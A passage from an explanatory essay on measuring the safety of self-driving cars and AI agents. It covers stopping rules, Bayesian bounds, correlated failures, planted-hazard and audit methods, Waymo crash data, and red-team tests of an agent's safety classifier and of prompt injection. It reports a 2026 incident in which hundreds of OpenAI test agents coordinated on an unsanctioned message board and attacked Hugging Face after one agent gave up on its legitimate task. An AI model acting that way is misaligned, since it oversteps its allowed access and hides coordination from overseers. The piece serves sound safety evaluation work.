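A test is also weaker evidence if the testers decide when to stop as they go along. A car with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. If the company makes a small update that doesn't improve safety after each failed test and then starts again, the car has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An outsider who sees only the successful test would give it far too much weight.

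*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy by bounding the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The method recalculates the bound after each test. The guarantee holds at every step simultaneously, so testers can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are independent and come from an unchanging distribution.

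### Extrapolating the trend

A direct bound requires such long distances that people may want to use the falling trend instead. *Reliability growth models* do this formally. They treat a program as a collection of faults, each of which causes failures at random. When a failure reveals a fault, engineers try to fix it, so the intervals between failures tend to get longer. The models fit a curve to the past intervals to predict the next one.

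In one of the oldest versions, the Duane model, the expected number of failures in the first $m$ miles is

$$N(m) = a\,m^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the data. If $b$ is less than 1, the system is improving. With $b$ at 0.5, for example, the failure rate halves each time the total mileage quadruples.

Zhao and colleagues tested such models in an earlier conference paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They used 51 months of Waymo's Californian data, which included 528 disengagements. The data gave only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random points within each month. They then used the models to predict, after each disengagement, how far the cars would drive before the next one.

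The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers corrected each model using its own past errors, which brought the predictions much closer together. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. That agrees well with Waymo's reported 2018 average of 11,017 miles. When events are randomly spaced, the median distance between them is about 69% of the average, which here is 7,600 miles.

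Zhao and colleagues recommend disengagement prediction models for planning road tests, where a company needs to know roughly how many disengagements to expect. They reject these models for deciding whether a car is safe, even when past predictions have been accurate. That decision depends on the prediction for the latest version, and not every update is an improvement, even when the overall trend is. If the latest update has made the car much worse, the model can't reflect this until the next failure.

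Waymo's figures show such a break. After years of improvement, its disengagement rate nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021. A model fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted the increase, whether the new vehicle or the busier streets caused it.

That break was easy to see afterward, but an update that adds a rare, deadly fault might barely change the disengagement rate. The defect behind Cruise's 2023 crash would have changed the company's published figure by 1% or less.

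Other researchers are more willing to use disengagement rates. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) treats the rate as representative of the reliability of a vehicle's AI. The disagreement is partly about what "reliability" means, since a car that rarely hands over control is reliable in the everyday sense that it keeps going.

Zhao and colleagues say a company could use a trend in a safety argument if it could show that every update makes hazardous failures rarer, though they note that no one has yet devised a way to show this and that it may be infeasible. The company could also use a growth model's prediction as a starting belief and then test the current version. To do that, it would have to correct its logs as described earlier and show that the model's predictions at 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely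 checked.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics combines test results with earlier beliefs, which can considerably shorten the test needed. But it usually requires a complete *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, set before the test. Engineers may be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this target", but not a whole distribution. Any distribution they choose adds assumptions, and with few or no failures in the data, these assumptions can determine the answer.

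Zhao and colleagues' *conservative Bayesian inference* asks only for the one statement. It considers all the priors that are compatible with it and uses whichever gives the least favourable result. The theorem for a test without failures uses these symbols:

- $X$ is the unknown true failure rate per mile.
- $\varepsilon$ is the engineers' target for that rate.
- $\theta$ is their confidence, before the test, that the system meets the target.
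- $p$ is the bound they want to claim, which must be higher than $\varepsilon$.
- $n$ is the number of miles the system has driven without a failure.

Whatever the rest of the prior looks like, the probability that the system meets the bound is then at least

$$\Pr(X \le p \mid \text{no failures in } n \text{ miles}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

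In the least favourable case, the system either just meets the target, with probability $\theta$, or is just worse than the bound, with probability $1-\theta$. A bad system in that position is the hardest kind to expose by testing. Setting the right-hand side equal to the confidence $c$ that the engineers want gives the distance they need:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

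For example, suppose a company is already 90% confident that its cars kill fewer than one person per 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% confident that they kill fewer than one per 100 million miles. With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, $p = 10^{-8}$ and $c = 0.95$, it needs about 75 million miles without a death. The rule of three would require 300 million.

The company needs less evidence because of its prior. It started with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and wants odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. The table shows the results for other starting odds, and the chance that a car just worse than the bound would still pass.

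| Confidence before the test | Clean miles needed | Chance that a car just over the bound passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 519 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 297 million | 5% |
| 80% | 157 million | 21% |
| 90% | 75 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

A company that is 90% confident beforehand can therefore meet the standard with a test that a car just over the bound would pass almost half the time. A company that is 95% confident needn't test at all. The calculation is correct if the company's prior confidence is justified, but if the 90% is wishful thinking, the shorter test offers little protection against that mistake.

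The method limits wishful thinking in two ways. First, no amount of driving without a death can support a bound stricter than the target $\varepsilon$, because the prior doesn't specify how far below $\varepsilon$ the rate might be. Second, a single death greatly increases the distance required. If nobody can rule out rates as low as one in $10^{15}$, the limit Zhao and colleagues use, one death raises the distance in the example from 75 million miles to about 1.7 billion. The least favourable prior then puts the 90% on a car so safe that a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence for the higher rates in the other 10%.

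### Where the confidence could come from

A falling intervention rate can't justify 90% confidence in a rate of one death per 10 billion miles, for the same reasons that it is weak evidence of safety in general. Zhao and colleagues look for that confidence in the car's design instead. A relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, might need no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They could then check what share of similar systems, verified in the same way, had proved free of dangerous faults.

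*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design in which the main software, however complicated it is, must submit evidence that each action is safe. To keep driving straight ahead, for instance, it might submit laser-scanner readings that show no obstacle in the car's path. A small monitor checks the evidence and blocks the action if the check fails. Checking the evidence is much simpler than driving, so the monitor can be small enough for engineers to prove that its code is correct.

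The proof doesn't cover the sensors and brakes, which the monitor still relies on. Jackson and colleagues concede that an argument from design lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, but note that engineers rely on such arguments elsewhere, as when they analyse a skyscraper's structure instead of testing whether it collapses. Zhao and colleagues consider it an open question how to justify prior beliefs as strong as self-driving cars would require.

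### What an update does to a clean record

Jackson and colleagues also point out that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are equally strict, and say that changing a single line of the planning software would mean driving all 30 billion miles again. But companies update their software often and still quote their total mileage.

Zhao and colleagues calculated cases between these extremes. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given the same 90% prior, that is enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. How far the new version must drive depends on how sure the company is that the update did not make it less safe.

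| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even with a 1% doubt about the update, the company must drive more than a quarter as many miles as in the original test. If it is only 80% confident in the update, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the company has only a weaker belief about the update in place of its strong prior about the design. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, where the doubt is about the roads instead of the code.

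This problem is worse for developers of AI agents. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the new version has been trained further, and nobody can list what has changed. It would take a lot of evidence to be 99% confident that the new version is no worse in any dangerous respect. The 10 million reviewed actions of the old agent may be only weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

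### Failures that come together

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Copies of the same model can break that assumption by making the same mistake for the same reason or by influencing one another.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack.

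*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack spread. One agent set up the board after deciding it couldn't solve its task legitimately, and more than 50 others posted there within a few hours. Another agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious upload that made the site's server reveal unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the same method.

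If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to do so. The 700 are 58% of the 1,200 but a much smaller share of all the agents in the experiments. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR.

If a developer had tested 1,200 agents one at a time and seen no attack, the rule of three would have put the chance of an attack at no more than 0.25% per agent, or three attackers in the next 1,200. That bound might have been correct for agents working alone, but it would not have applied to agents sharing a message board. To bound the risk from connected groups, the developer would have to count each group as one trial. After a single clean trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of an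 attack, which is too high to be useful.

Clustering matters even when agents don't communicate. The 10 million clean actions might come from 10,000 sessions of 1,000 actions each, and whether something goes wrong might depend mostly on the session. The review then amounts to 10,000 trials, with a bound of 3 bad sessions in 10,000. The next billion actions would make up a million sessions, of which up to 300 could be bad. The earlier limit was 300 harmful actions, but each of these 300 sessions could contain hundreds.

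Cars that run the same software also share its faults. The San Francisco power cut described earlier stopped Waymo's cars repeatedly for the same reason. Shared faults can also stay hidden until particular conditions occur. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition rests on three videos, and the agency has not ruled on it. If the allegation is correct, the fault could affect a fleet of about 1,000 cars, and driving during the school holidays would not have revealed it, however many miles the cars covered without incident.

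Shared faults also weaken backup systems. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model checking its work misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. If the checker is a copy of the same model and has the same blind spots, a dangerous action could get through as often as once in 1,000 tasks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes separately certified layers of protection for agents and lists correlated failures of a shared underlying model as an open problem.

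Bounds can still be useful, but they have to be stated with their assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, warns against treating them as unconditional safety claims. The bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and they can change substantially when those assumptions change.

### How strict a bound needs to be

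Most uses of AI don't need a bound of one in 100 million. If a coding agent spoils a file under version control, its user loses a few minutes, and if a farm robot stops in an empty field, its owner has to walk out to it. Zhao and colleagues make the same point. For a vehicle on restricted ground where one failure per 1,000 miles is acceptable, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure can be enough with a strong prior, and the rule of three requires only 3,000.

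The objection is correct but limited, as a simple version of the rule shows. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens no more than once in a given period on average, a company needs a clean record three times as long as that period, at the scale at which it will operate. A company that can accept 1,000 spoiled files a day needs only a few minutes of clean traffic, but one that can accept one catastrophe in ten years needs 30 years' worth. The bound an agent needs therefore depends on its number of users as well as its task. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster per session may be acceptable for a firm with 1,000 sessions a year, but a vendor with a billion sessions a year would have about 1,000 disasters annually.

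A second objection is that waiting for strict bounds leads to avoidable deaths. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". The surgeon argues that doctors stop a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and notes that more than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in a year. Writers with a forthcoming book reply in the same article that regulators would halt a drug trial that had caused as many deaths and injuries as the testing of these cars.

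The surgeon has a point about timing, because no company could have started a driverless service if regulators had first demanded 275 million miles without a fatality. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety in advance. Rather than propose such a requirement, they called for other test methods and for rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

Driving non-stop, a fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's, would cover in about five months the distance that would take 100 cars 12.5 years. Injuries are frequent enough to measure much sooner, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. A regulator could let a fleet grow in stages and require a tighter bound at each stage, although passengers and pedestrians would bear the remaining risk while the miles accumulated.

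That approach works when the worst single event is a crash, because a small fleet can do only limited harm before someone stops it. It works less well for an agent that could do large-scale damage in a single event, because the developer would get evidence from the first such event too late to prevent the damage.

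## When a falling rate is informative, and what to measure with it

A company that removes the drivers from its cars in stages has to approve the first stage before it has many crashes to count. Interventions are most useful at that point because they are much more common than crashes. In 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019, Waymo's cars came into contact with something 20 times. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* doesn't give the number of disengagements, but there must have been more than 27,000. When Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, 27 disengagements ended in contact, and those were fewer than 0.1% of the total.

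If the cars became 10% worse and nothing else changed, we could detect it within weeks from 27,000 disengagements a year, but we couldn't reliably detect it in a decade from 20 contacts a year.

Each disengagement can also help engineers find a fault. Waymo simulates what the car would have done without the disengagement, uses the result to develop a fix if the behaviour was poor, and adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing later software. The trend in the disengagement rate also helps engineers plan road tests, a use that Zhao and colleagues recommend.

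### One gate among several

A high intervention rate can stop a premature launch. Under a permitting framework proposed by SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, a company would have to complete 2 million test miles with fewer than one disengagement per 200 miles before it could remove its drivers. It would also have to match national averages for human drivers on crashes, injuries and deaths, and stay below limits on unplanned stops and on obstructing emergency crews.

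SFCTA calls disengagements a leading metric, meaning an event that may harm nobody but can signal poor performance later. The disengagement limit no longer applies once a company moves on to commercial driverless service. The limits on unplanned stops and on obstructing emergency crews become stricter at each further stage, while the limits on crashes, injuries and deaths stay the same.

Delphi's early test cars, which had a disengagement every 18 miles, would have failed this gate. Cruise's cars would have passed it in 2022 with a rate 480 times better than required, a year before one of them dragged a pedestrian. That is acceptable for a gate meant to reject the worst systems, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof of safety. SFCTA similarly distinguishes "risk management", which limits the public's exposure to danger, from "proof-of-safety", which requires statistical evidence of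 outcomes. Its framework is mainly about risk management.

SFCTA tried the framework on a simulated company called Omicron. During testing, Omicron had 1,501 disengagements in 2.6 million miles, or one every 1,742 miles, and moved on to a driverless pilot. It then had one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles. Its collision rate was therefore more than twice the limit, which meant provisional status under the framework.

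The example shows why a regulator might want both measures. Collisions measure harm more directly than disengagements do, but at that mileage the number of collisions is mostly luck. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of at least one such collision. Omicron's disengagement count has a sampling error of only about 5%.

The framework is a proposal, and SFCTA describes its crash limits as placeholders. California has stopped collecting disengagement reports, so a regulator that wanted to use this gate would have to resume collecting them.

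### Making two periods comparable

A falling intervention rate is good evidence of fewer hazards if the company keeps the exposure, the counting rule and the software version fixed, and measures how many hazards its overseers catch. If the exposure changes, the company can standardise the rates. If the counting rule changes, it can recount old events under the new rule, provided it kept its full logs.

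The rate should be measured on a fixed version of the system, even though improvement comes from updates, because an update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that results from an earlier version of a machine-learning component can be carried over at all, because nobody can explain such components well enough. They also expect cars trying out a new component to have a different disengagement rate from cars running a finished system, so a company should count the two separately.

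A company can fix the version and still measure a trend by comparing blocks of driving:

1. It freezes one version of the software and decides how many miles to drive on each kind of road, at what times and in what weather.
2. It drives those miles and keeps a record of every takeover, including the trivial ones.
3. It freezes the next version and repeats the same mix of driving.
4. It applies one counting rule to both logs.

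It would be better still to run both versions in the same weeks, assign them to cars at random and not tell the drivers which one they have. Differences in the weather, or drivers' growing trust in the cars, would then be very unlikely to explain a gap between the two.

The blocks have to be long enough to distinguish an improvement from chance. If the old version needed 40 interventions and the new one 24 over the same distance, the rate would have fallen by 40%, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

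Even this design doesn't guarantee that drivers catch the same share of hazards in both versions. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the better network's remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor to catch. A company therefore also needs to find out which interventions were necessary and what its overseers missed.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

A log of takeovers doesn't show which ones prevented a collision. Waymo's study of the 6.1 million Phoenix miles estimated this by replaying every disengagement:

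1. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration when the driver took over. It runs the software version that was in the car that day on the recorded sensor data.
2. Researchers check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movements. Someone who would have had a reason to brake or swerve now does so, after a realistic delay.
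4. If the two still touch, researchers estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver takes over and keeps going. In the replay, the car slows down and the recorded vehicle behind it carries on at full speed and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

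The study found 47 contacts, counting both those that happened and those that would have happened without the driver.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Injury possible, airbag deployed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 47 |

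(The cars really had 20 contacts. Two would have been worse if the driver hadn't acted, so the study counts those as simulated.)

By this estimate, the drivers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts. Thirteen of the 17 events that could have caused an injury came from the simulations, so the cars' actual crash record left out most of the evidence about how they would have performed without the drivers. Nearly all the events involved a mistake by another road user, such as driving on the wrong side of the road at night.

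The replays also show that a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of safety. In Google's earlier simulations, about one in five safety takeovers would have ended in a collision, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements in this study. The rates probably differ mainly because this study counted every disengagement, including routine ones. If Waymo had halved the routine disengagements, its overall rate would have fallen by almost half with hardly any effect on collisions.

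The results depend on several assumptions. The human model gives each road user one fixed response, although a real driver might be looking at a phone. Waymo acknowledges that some of the simulated contacts might not have happened and that some of the harmless takeovers might have ended in collisions. If one in 1,000 of the harmless takeovers had ended in a collision, there would be at least 27 more contacts. The human model is also used only when the paths already overlap, so it can change a takeover's classification to harmless but can't find a collision that the first check missed.

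The simulations cover only a few seconds and leave out any second impact. Waymo defends this by noting that in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, there is either no second impact or one no worse than the first. But Cruise's 2023 crash was an exception, because the car stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian.

Replaying old takeovers with new software would also be misleading. Waymo's engineers had used the 2019 disengagements to improve the software, so later versions would do unusually well on them. A company that wants to compare versions this way needs takeovers that its engineers haven't used to improve the software.

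Waymo also says that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and it uses other simulations and closed-course tests to study those crashes. A replay starts from a takeover, as the Munich review does, so it can't reveal a hazard that the driver missed.

### Planting known hazards

The most direct way to measure detection is to create hazards on purpose and count how many the overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight rules set out what overseers must be able to do, but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

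For a coding agent, the company writes a set of dangerous commands, puts them into permission prompts at random moments and makes sure approving one has no effect. The share that users refuse is an estimate of the detection probability, $d$. Anthropic ran this experiment with 1,053 testers and estimated $d$ at 13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points.

The company can then correct its intervention log for the commands users missed. If users with that detection rate refused 20 truly dangerous commands in a month, the agent probably proposed about 147, and about 127 got through.

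Showing that overseers are reliable takes more planted hazards than showing that they aren't. If a driver catches all 20 planted hazards, the driver's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that overseers catch at least 99% of hazards, a company would need to plant about 300 and see no misses.

Planting hazards also makes them more common, and people are better at noticing common things. If a company hid a dangerous command in every tenth prompt, its users would be more alert during the test than they normally are. One in every 1,000 would be more realistic, but planting 300 hazards would then require 300,000 prompts. That is feasible for a popular agent, since 300 users who each see 100 prompts a day would reach that total in ten days.

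Testing how often human supervisors catch planted errors is much harder with cars. A company could make the software ignore a dummy pedestrian on a closed track, but a driver on a test track expects something to happen, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high. The test would be most useful if drivers did poorly, since they would probably do even worse on ordinary roads.

Planted hazards also have to resemble real ones. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, and people would presumably catch fewer of the subtle ones.

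### Auditing a random sample

A company can also look for missed hazards directly by reviewing periods when nobody intervened. Suppose an agent completes 500,000 sessions without an intervention in a month. The company picks 1,000 at random and gives experts enough time to examine them properly. If the experts find hazards in six, the company would estimate that 3,000 of the 500,000 sessions contained a hazard nobody caught. With only six cases, the true number could be from about 1,100 to 6,500.

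The sample has to be random, unlike Uber's reviews of its test drivers' footage, which usually followed a reported violation.

A plain random sample tends to miss rare problems. If the experts found nothing in the 1,000 sessions, up to 1,500 of the 500,000 could still contain a hazard. To catch more of these, the company can take a separate, larger sample of the riskiest work. Only about eight in 1,000 of the tool calls Anthropic studied appeared irreversible, so an auditor looking for irreversible mistakes should draw 1,000 calls from that group alone. To estimate the overall rate, the company then weights each group's rate by the group's share of all calls.

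### Comparing two reviewers

The experts doing the audit will miss things too. If two of them review the same material independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all hazards. If her 30 are half of the total, the total is 60. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards found and $m$ of them shared,

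$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together they found 50 different hazards, since 20 of the 70 findings are duplicates. The estimate therefore implies that there are 10 more that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

The method assumes that the hazards one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. This is seldom quite true, because a hazard that is obvious to one reviewer tends to be obvious to the other. Suppose there were another 40 hazards that neither reviewer could recognise. The true total would be 100, and 50 of those would be missing from both lists, but the lists would not change and the formula would still give 60.

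In the extreme case, two reviewers with identical blind spots produce identical lists, and the formula concludes that they have missed nothing. Two copies of the same AI model could come close to this. (If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of hazard, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.)

Anthropic's experiment provides a check on the formula because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and 137 of these were caught by both. The formula estimates a total of about 978, only 7% below the actual 1,053. But it implies that the testers and the classifier both missed the same 35 commands, when the actual number was 110.

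Although the testers and the classifier were very different reviewers, their shared blind spots still hid two thirds of what both had missed. A company should therefore treat the result as a minimum and choose reviewers that are as different as possible.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Once cars have driven far enough without anyone on board to take over, crashes can replace interventions as the main evidence. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

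| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

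Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal regulator, and include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. It also raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

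Waymo did this analysis itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the company who agrees that outside research would be more credible, but points out that the data are public and "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, has since done its own analysis, although it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

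IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers would have had to overlook about 140 reportable crashes for Waymo to be no better than human drivers.

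The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The advantage also varied by type of crash. The study, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Some critics aren't persuaded. Zipper (2026) interviewed several of them for *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, six months before the IIHS study appeared. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow urban streets. Waymo's benchmark partly answers this by leaving out freeways, but the result then doesn't apply to freeways. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways,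 where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the IIHS study.

Philip Koopman, the researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, which lowers the injury rate because an empty car has nobody in it to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by just as much. Its cars also had 93% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. Empty seats may explain some of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it.

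Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that safety claims should include the help the cars get from remote staff. The crash record covers the cars and staff working together. This is appropriate while Waymo keeps using remote staff, because the public shares the road with cars that have that help. But the record wouldn't justify cutting the number of staff or running the cars without them.

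Liu and Koopman also objected to combining miles from different software versions, and Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the total by version would weaken the statistics. It also says that it decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using a separate set of tests rather than the crash comparison.

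Restarting the mile count for each new version would be less of a problem for Waymo than its answer suggests, at least for injuries. If a new version kept the current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its first 3 million miles would almost always be enough to show with 95% confidence that it was better than the human benchmark, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Detecting a smaller decline in safety, such as a doubling of Waymo's own rate, would take longer.

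Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though Zipper says Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated a death rate worse than the national average of about one per 80 million miles. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or more deaths over that distance nearly half the time. The calculation also counts a death against Waymo whenever one of its cars was involved, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

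Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo's cars will need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately from other crashes.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is strong, and it does not depend on a falling intervention rate. Waymo's published disengagement rate in California was higher in 2025 than in 2020.

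### Tests of auto mode

Auto mode is designed to reduce human approvals, so Anthropic's case for the mode's safety rests on separate tests: the experiment with planted commands, a comparison of real sessions and two rounds of outside attacks.

To compare manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10: how severe any harm was, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant permanent damage to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tried.

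Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The percentages therefore depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged, as well as how many harmful ones. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each group were harmful. The harmful share would be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode would look much safer even if both modes had the same total number of sessions and did the same amount of harm.

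Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of harmful sessions per 100,000 in each mode, based on a review that includes a random sample of unflagged sessions. Assigning the mode at random would be better still, because users chose their own.

The outside attacks tested the classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

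Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the ones it had seen. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, it would now miss about 8%. Anthropic warns that neither rate applies to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

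The other evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, looked at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in a file to take control of the agent. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

Even with auto mode off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude. If all three models faced the full set, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test can barely show whether auto mode helped. The ten runs of each scenario also aren't independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, zero successes is still consistent with a success rate of about 4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and someone trying to defeat auto mode would adapt them.

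The same evaluation has better evidence for automated review in general. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had full access, and 5.8% when Codex used its own automated reviewer. This model was more vulnerable, so a reviewer had more attacks to prevent.

Anthropic paid for the tester study and the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but the tests are still more informative than a count of approvals because in each one, researchers looked for dangerous actions and checked what happened to them. The experiment with planted commands provides the strongest evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

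Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers in the study caught little, but they saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Someone who has to approve only a few important changes can give each more attention.
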